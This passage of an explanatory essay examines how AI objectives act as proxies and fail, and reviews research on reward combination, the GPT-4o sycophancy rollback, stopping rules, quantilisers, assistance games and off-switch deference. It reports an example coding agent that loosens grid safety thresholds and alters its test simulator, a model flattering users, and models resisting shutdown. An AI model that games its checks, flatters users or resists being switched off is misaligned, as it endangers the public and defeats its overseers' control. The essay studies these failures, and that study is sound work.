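The proposal moves some of the difficulty to the first step. A system that treats a dangerous request as casual conversation will apply the wrong constraints, and one that too readily treats requests as dangerous will refuse harmless ones. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the component making this choice could become an unreliable proxy. They also leave open who has the authority to define the objectives. Their position paper contains no experiments, but they suggest a reasonable one in which a system receives pairs of nearly identical requests that call for different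 behaviour, such as the two letters.

### Several rewards in training

Developers already train language models on more than one reward. In an encouraging 2025 experiment, Damani and colleagues rewarded both correctness and honest confidence. Calibration on the training task improved greatly, with little loss of accuracy. The added term measured something the first reward had left out, and its mathematical form kept the two from conflicting.

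Most combinations have no such guarantee, so the weights matter. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes training search agents, which are language models that look up information before they answer. The main reward scores the final answer from 0 to 1. The second reward, also from 0 to 1, measures progress in finding the right documents and has a weight of 0.25. Since the second reward can add at most 0.25, a perfect answer always earns more than a completely wrong one.

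When two attempts have similar answer scores, their search scores can reverse their ranking. Suppose one attempt scores 0.6 for its answer and 0.1 for its search, and another scores 0.5 for its answer and 0.9 for its search. With a weight of 0.25 on the search score, the totals are 0.625 and 0.725, so training favours the worse answer. With a weight of 0.1, the totals are 0.61 and 0.59, and the better answer stays ahead. The team checked for such reversals before training with the combined reward, by applying several weights to 3,840 saved attempts in groups of five.

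The bonus is useful because this kind of training compares attempts at the same question. If all five answers are wrong, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. With the bonus, it can still learn that one attempt came closer to the right documents. A smaller weight makes reversals rarer but reduces this guidance when some of the answers are right.

Rubric rewards take the idea further by having a person or another model grade an answer on each of a list of criteria. For a question about a drug dose, the criteria might be that the answer gives the correct maximum, mentions kidney function, explains when to call a doctor, uses plain language and is polite. A rubric shows why an answer scored badly, which a single overall rating does not. If the graders' errors on five equally weighted criteria are independent and equally large, averaging the five scores also reduces the typical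 error by more than half.

But developers usually add the grades up before training, and the total has the faults of any weighted sum. An answer with the wrong dose could meet the other four criteria and score 4 out of 5, while a curt answer with the right dose scores 2. As with the three treatments, the remedy is to make the correct dose a condition for earning any points. Averaging does not correct errors that the graders share. If they all overrate long answers, the average of five grades will exaggerate the value of length as much as a single grade would.

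### How an extra signal made GPT-4o worse

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update and said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on sycophancy*. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the chatbot's answers, which was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also included changes to memory and to how recent the model's data were. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. The company said the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy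 in check", in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.

Changes that are harmless individually can add up to a harmful result. Suppose the main reward favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 0.4 points, and each of three changes favours flattery by 0.15. With any one change, honesty still leads by 0.25, and with any two it leads by 0.1. With all three, flattery leads by 0.05, but a team that tested the changes one at a time would approve them all.

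OpenAI tested the complete update. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the offline evaluations (tests run before release) did not catch the problem, and the new model did well in A/B tests with a small number of users. Expert testers also tried it, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some of them felt it was slightly off. Their instructions covered tone and style but did not explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the good A/B results.

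The A/B tests were poorly suited to finding this fault because OpenAI judges them partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data that the new reward used. If people tend to approve of flattery, it raises both the training reward and the test result. OpenAI also considers side-by-side preferences and usage, which may have the same weakness.

This is OpenAI's own diagnosis, and it does not separate the effect of the thumbs data from the effects of the other changes. Still, it is good evidence that adding a signal is not automatically safe. In a weighted sum, every new term reduces the relative influence of the old ones, including any that were preventing a problem nobody had thought to measure. A fixed minimum for honesty would not have weakened in this way, but OpenAI would first have needed a test that could detect sycophancy. Its immediate plan was to give much more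 weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is a better proxy but takes longer to measure.

### What a longer list still omits

Thomas and Uminsky recommend using a varied set of metrics and not reducing them to one score. Their example is the law firm Clifford Chance, which used to base bonuses on the hours a lawyer billed. It replaced this with seven criteria, including quality of work, mentoring and integrity. Seven measures are harder to game than one. The firm must still turn them into one bonus for each lawyer, but a partner who sees all seven can notice that someone with excellent client reviews has stopped training junior colleagues.

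More metrics help only if they measure something the others miss. At least 22 American states were using software to grade essays when Thomas and Uminsky wrote in 2020. The software mainly measured sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and subject-verb agreement. Computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words scored well, because none of these measures depends on whether an essay makes sense. Adding a measure of punctuation would not have helped, because gibberish can be punctuated correctly.

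Sometimes an outcome can't be measured until it is too late to use the result. Dawes wanted to choose students who would eventually fulfil themselves as professionals, and noted that a department could not assess this until at least 20 years after they finished their doctorates. In other cases, nobody knows yet what to measure. Thomas and Uminsky quote Chris Wiggins, chief data scientist at the New York Times, who argues that since nobody can foresee everything users will experience, nobody can know in advance which metrics would record it. He therefore wants data scientists to work with people who interview users, or to learn to interview users themselves.

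## Does it help to optimise less, or to leave the system unsure of its objective?

Even if designers can't foresee everything a metric will miss, they can limit how hard a system optimises it. They can also build the system to treat the metric as evidence about what people want rather than a complete statement of it.

### Stopping early

When Gao and colleagues optimised language models against small reward models, the true score rose before it fell. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the fall, but a developer who cannot measure the true score does not know when it peaks. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that requires only the proxy reward and a limit on how far it can differ from the true reward.

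Their geometric explanation treats a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, as a point in space. The point's coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. Multiplying each frequency by the reward for that action and adding up the results gives the policy's expected reward. A reward function is therefore a direction in this space, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. The proxy and the true reward are two directions with an angle between them. Only some combinations of frequencies are possible, and these fill a region with flat walls.

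A walker wants to go as far north as possible but has a faulty compass that leads them northeast. In open country they still do well, since every 100 metres takes them 71 metres north. Then they reach a fence that runs 20 degrees south of east. Every 100 metres along it takes them 42 metres further northeast but 34 metres back south. Similarly, in training, the proxy reward and the true reward can both rise until the policy reaches a boundary. The policy may then move along the boundary in a direction that raises the proxy but lowers the true reward.

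Under the rule, the walker stops when progress northeast per metre walked drops below sin θ, where θ is the largest possible compass error. If the compass could be wrong by 45 degrees, the threshold is 0.71. Following the fence gives only 0.42, so the walker stops there. If the error is at most 20 degrees, the threshold is 0.34 and the walker can safely continue, because following the fence then makes progress in every possible true direction.

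Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with proxies at various angles to the true reward. Without the rule, the true reward eventually dropped in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 results. With it, the true reward never dropped, but stopping early sacrificed between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops optimisation as soon as any of the possible true rewards might start to fall, even though most of the others would still be rising. This caution may be worthwhile where a decline would be disastrous, but a courier firm would probably rather take the risk.

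The guarantee also depends on θ. If the proxy is further from the true reward than the designers assumed, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward. For a general-purpose chatbot, this requires experts whose judgement covers everything its users care about, and developers turned to a proxy because such judgement is hard to obtain.

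### Choosing at random from the best options

Jessica Taylor proposed a different limit in 2016, called a quantiliser. It starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the plans that careful employees would write. It ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random.

Suppose the trusted distribution consists of 1,000 equally likely plans, and one of them would be disastrous for a reason the proxy misses. Picking a plan at random carries a 0.001 chance of disaster. With q = 0.01, the quantiliser picks at random from the top ten plans by proxy score. In the worst case, the disastrous plan is among those ten, and the chance of disaster is 0.1. If that plan had the highest score, a system that maximised the proxy would choose it every time.

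Keeping only the top fraction q makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely as before, so expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. In the example, the chance of disaster is at most 0.01 at q = 0.1, but at q = 0.001 the limit is 1, which gives no protection. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, because it makes any answer at most n times as likely. Choosing the best of 100 answers has the same limit as q = 0.01, but choosing from 60,000, as Gao and colleagues did, gives no useful limit unless harmful answers are extremely rare.

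The limit has several conditions:

- Harm cannot be negative, so an unusually good result cannot offset a bad one in the average.
- The trusted distribution has to be safe in the circumstances where the system acts. A plan may be harmless when one employee carries it out but harmful when a million copies of a program do.
- The limit covers a single decision. With a 0.1 chance of disaster each time, ten independent decisions carry a 65 per cent chance of at least one.

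A quantiliser can also choose only from plans its source might produce. If careful employees would never think of a cure for a disease, the best 1 per cent of their plans won't include one.

### Is there a safe level of capability?

People hope that very capable systems will do things nobody knows how to do, such as curing cancer, so a designer might reward the result without specifying how to achieve it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes. Training a system to imitate people's actions is not consequentialist in this sense, because it scores the actions themselves. The paper argues that a fixed consequentialist objective tends to lead to catastrophe once the system is capable enough.

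One example is a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This creates a serious risk of a huge blackout. An agent that changed code at random would hardly ever get a change accepted, so the danger comes from the agent's competence.

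One definition of catastrophe compares a result with two baselines. An untrained robot that moves at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward might rearrange the world to increase that reward, which would be far worse. A result is catastrophic if it is worse than a chosen threshold between the two.

They then calculate how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to avoid catastrophe. In the simplest version of their model, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and

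bits of information ≥ D / p

where p is the chance that a given outcome is attainable. D is the KL divergence between the chance of safety that people require and the share of outcomes that are safe. The division by p arises because identifying one safe outcome is not enough if the system can't bring it about. Designers need to identify about 1/p of them before they can expect one to be attainable.

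Suppose 1 per cent of outcomes are safe and people require only a 50 per cent chance of safety. Then D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits. A person who compares two outcomes provides at most one bit, so the objective requires at least 2.3 million comparisons. If p is one in a billion, it requires at least 2.3 billion.

Marklund and colleagues guess that describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that designers might need to list millions or billions of outcomes, but the real numbers could be much higher or lower. The simple version treats outcomes as unrelated, so a system that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. A second theorem lets the system generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, but they assume that similar outcomes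 are either all attainable or all unattainable. If people could teach a system a category as broad as "the lights stay on safely", it could nearly always reach some outcome in that category, so p would be close to 1 and the requirement would be small. The conclusion therefore depends on how well systems generalise from what people tell them, and the paper leaves a fuller treatment of this to later work.

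They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Designers can add a penalty for moving away from the harmless baseline, much like the one developers use in reward training. However little information designers can provide, some combination of proxy and penalty strength makes the system do better than the baseline. The theorem requires only that some of the best baseline policies turn out better than others. But it gives no method for finding the right penalty, and the improvement could be tiny.

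The argument does not apply directly to most current systems. Developers usually train a model for a limited time and then fix its parameters, so it is not explicitly maximising anything when people use it. Marklund and colleagues note that such a model might still behave as if it were, and list this as an open problem.

### When no single ranking is acceptable

Marklund and colleagues assume that people have a true reward function, even if nobody can write it down. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that some ethical questions may have no satisfactory ranking of outcomes at all. He draws on population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different numbers of people. One theorem, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, shows that four plausible principles contradict one another. Suppose that welfare is a number and that any life above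 0 is worth living:

1. Start with 1,000 people at 100. Raise them all to 101 and add a million people at 1. The original people are better off and the new lives are worth living, so the result is no worse than before.
2. Put all 1,001,000 people at 2. This removes a great deal of inequality, so it is at least as good again.
3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. This is clearly better.
4. However, a world where everyone's life is barely worth living is no better than the original 1,000 people with excellent lives.

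The first three principles together imply that the last population is better than the original one, which contradicts the fourth. Any objective function that ranks these populations must break at least one principle.

Few AI systems choose between populations, but Eckersley argues that similar conflicts arise in smaller decisions. Software that allocates doctors' time, for example, trades off the length and quality of different people's lives. Learning the objective from human feedback does not remove the conflict if the result is still a complete ranking, because the people giving feedback hold the conflicting principles themselves.

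He would let the objective leave some comparisons undecided. At least two of the four must be undecided, because if only one were, the other three would settle it. Alternatively, the objective can give each comparison a probability. At best, each of the four principles then has a 75 per cent chance of holding. In a cycle of n steps, at least one principle has at least a 1/n chance of failing.

The system then needs a rule for acting when it is unsure. Eckersley suggests that it take the option most likely to be best if that option leads the next by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. With a margin of 20 percentage points, a system that gives two treatments a 55 and a 30 per cent chance of being best would choose the first. If the chances were 45 and 40 per cent, it would ask a doctor.

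Some philosophers avoid the contradiction by giving up one of the principles, which makes a complete ranking possible. Eckersley replies that building that choice into a system is irresponsible while people disagree so much about it. This is persuasive for a system used in a hospital, but a site that recommends films can probably manage with an ordinary ranking.

He also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of an open-ended objective will nearly always try to disempower others, and that agents unsure of their objective will not, unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither claim. The second is especially doubtful because money and computing power are useful for most goals, so an unsure agent might want to collect them while it finds out which goal is right.

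### Learning what people want

Russell bases his alternative to the standard model on uncertainty about the objective. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its main source of information about them is human behaviour. Uncertainty about preferences is separate from uncertainty about facts, so a chatbot that is perfectly calibrated about drug doses may still have no information about whether a patient would rather avoid pain or stay alert.

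Russell expresses the idea mathematically as an assistance game. A person and a machine act together and receive the same payoff, but only the person knows the payoff function. The machine starts with a probability for each possible function and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. The person may behave differently because the machine is watching, for example by demonstrating what they want.

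Russell points out that a system's uncertainty about people's preferences matters only if more evidence about them may arrive. Suppose a gardening robot is deciding whether to cut down an old tree. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the owner wants the tree gone, in which case felling it is worth 10, and a 40 per cent chance that the owner loves it, in which case felling it is worth −10. The average is 2, so a robot that could learn nothing more would cut the tree down, just as it would if it were certain that the job was worth 2.

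The objective that designers write down can also be evidence of what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed this idea in 2017 as inverse reward design, and illustrated it with a robot that crosses unfamiliar ground. Its designers write the reward with only grass and dirt paths in mind, so a robot that takes the reward literally will cross lava whenever that is the shortest way. Under inverse reward design, the robot assumes only that the stated reward leads to good behaviour in the places its designers had in mind. It can then infer how they feel about grass and dirt, but not about lava.

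Suppose a robot loses 4 points by taking a direct route across lava and 10 by taking a detour. If the lava might do 100 points of damage, the detour is better whenever the chance of damage is above 6 per cent. But if the robot gives equal probability to gaining 100 points from the lava and losing 100, the two possibilities cancel out and it takes the direct route. Inverse reward design therefore needs some extra caution about the unfamiliar, such as judging each route by its worst plausible value. The drawback is that the robot will also walk around harmless things its designers forgot to mention.

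### Would an unsure machine let people switch it off?

The gardening robot can also tell the owner what it is about to do and let the owner stop it. If the owner always decides correctly, the robot fells the tree in the 60 per cent of cases where that is worth 10 and does nothing in the rest. The average value is then 6, compared with 2 for going ahead without asking. Russell cites a general result that a machine uncertain about a person's preferences never loses by letting the person switch it off.

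The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and it can disappear if the owner makes mistakes. The table gives the average value of each choice:

| Robot's confidence that the owner wants the tree gone | Act without asking | Defer to an owner who is always right | Defer to an owner who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

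If the owner is fallible, the robot does better to act alone once it is more than 90 per cent confident. That would be sensible if its confidence were justified, but a robot that was 95 per cent sure for a bad reason would also ignore the owner, and that is when people most need an off switch. Some mistakes cannot be corrected by any amount of evidence. If the designers gave the robot no way to represent the possibility that people value old trees, it will never learn that they do by watching the owner.

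Neth argued in 2025 that deference is not guaranteed, and the calculation rests on assumptions that can fail. It assumes that the robot chooses by expected value. An agent that follows some other decision rules, including some cautious ones, can prefer to reject free information. The calculation also assumes that the robot expects the owner's decision to reveal what the owner really wants. A robot that thought the owner was confused or badly informed would have less reason to wait.

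In his later paper, Neth argues that teaching a machine people's preferences seems no easier than constructing a good proxy, because by standard results in decision theory, learning someone's preferences amounts to learning their utility function. He also cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, although it is unclear how much of this is role-play. Even so, he thinks making sure people can switch a machine off is arguably easier than finding the right objective for every situation.

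Russell acknowledges that many questions remain open. If one neighbour loves the tree and another hates it, the robot needs a way to weigh their preferences. People's preferences also change, and a machine might satisfy them more easily by changing what people want. For example, a recommender system could encourage tastes that are easy to satisfy.

### Several reward models instead of one

Developers can bring some of this uncertainty into ordinary training by using an ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same answers. Where the models disagree, the score is less reliable. A cautious developer can use the lowest score, so that an answer must score well on every model. Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles help reduce overoptimisation.

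An invented example shows which errors this can catch:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average score | Lowest score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and correct | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.3 | 6 | 7 |
| Nonsense that two models overrate | 10 | 10 | 3 | 7.7 | 3 | 2 |
| Padded answer that all three overrate | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8.3 | 8 | 4 |

Judging each answer by the lowest score any model gives it rules out the nonsense answer, which would beat the correct one on average score. But the padded answer wins under both methods, because the models all make the same error.

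How much an ensemble helps therefore depends on why its members make mistakes. Suppose each of five models has a 10 per cent chance of overrating a particular bad answer. If their errors are independent, all five will overrate it only once in 100,000 times. If they all learned from the same raters, who liked long answers, they could all overrate it as often as one time in ten. Adding more models trained on the same comparisons would hardly reduce that figure. Neth similarly argues that a whole set of proxies can leave out the same attribute when nobody can measure it.

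### Changing the metric along the way

Designers can also replace a proxy before it does much harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model of a world with limited resources by adding regular checks on the machine. At each check, people can keep the current proxy, provide a new one or switch the machine off.

The choice of proxy depends on each attribute's sensitivity, which is how much utility an increase adds for the resources it uses:

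sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

In the recommender example, utility is the sum of four attributes whose squares can add up to at most 100. An attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), which is 0.5 at level 1 but only about 0.06 at level 9, so it makes sense to move resources from a high attribute to a low one.

Suppose the site starts with revenue at 1, quality and diversity at 3, and well-being at 9. At each stage the designers choose a proxy made up of one of the most sensitive attributes and one of the least sensitive. The machine maximises their sum and keeps the other two attributes constant:

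| Proxy | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 16 |
| Revenue + well-being | 6.4 | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
| Quality + well-being | 6.4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 19.4 |
| Revenue + diversity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The site reaches the best possible state, even though every proxy left out half of what people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method leads to an optimum more generally, given compactness and standard assumptions about the shapes of U and C.

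If the machine cannot hold the other attributes constant, the designers can still guarantee some improvement, but not the best result. They do this by putting the most sensitive attributes in the proxy, but the machine must also be efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources for the proxy. If it were not efficient, it might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the designers could rule out a loss only by switching it off at once.

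The machine must also change the world slowly enough for people to keep up, because each proxy is reliable only near the state people chose it for. If a proxy is reliable within a distance of 0.5 and the machine moves up to 0.1 a day, people have to check at least every five days. If the machine could cover that distance in a minute, people would have to check at least every minute and assess each new state within that time.

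Neth objects that these methods require the same measurements that designers lacked when they resorted to a proxy. To choose between revenue and well-being, designers must be able to measure both, and to calculate sensitivities they must know how each affects true utility. The result about reaching the optimum also requires the machine to hold the omitted attributes constant, which is hard to ensure if nobody can measure them. The result shows why a fixed proxy fails where a changing one could succeed, but it does not yet give companies a procedure they could follow.

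He therefore considers a weaker rule, which he calls "chill optimization". People construct the best proxy they can and let the machine optimise it until true utility starts to fall. Then they stop the machine, look for a better proxy and start again. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. The rule does not guarantee the best result, or even an improvement, since utility might fall from the beginning. But it prevents a long decline, as long as people notice the fall and the machine does not block the shutdown.

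The decline may be hard to notice. In the earlier recommender example starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), designers who noticed it immediately would stop near the peak utility of 20. If the damage to the community took a year to become visible, utility might already have fallen to its final value of 14.1. Neth adds that a government or company may have legal or institutional reasons to continue even after people notice.

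Designers also have to work out why well-being is falling. Suppose a recession makes a site's users less happy, while a new ranking makes them slightly happier than they would otherwise have been. Overall well-being falls, and designers who followed the rule would switch off a ranking that was helping. In a boom they might make the opposite mistake and keep a harmful ranking because well-being appeared to be rising. A control group that keeps the old ranking can separate the two effects, provided the company measures well-being in both groups and not just clicks.
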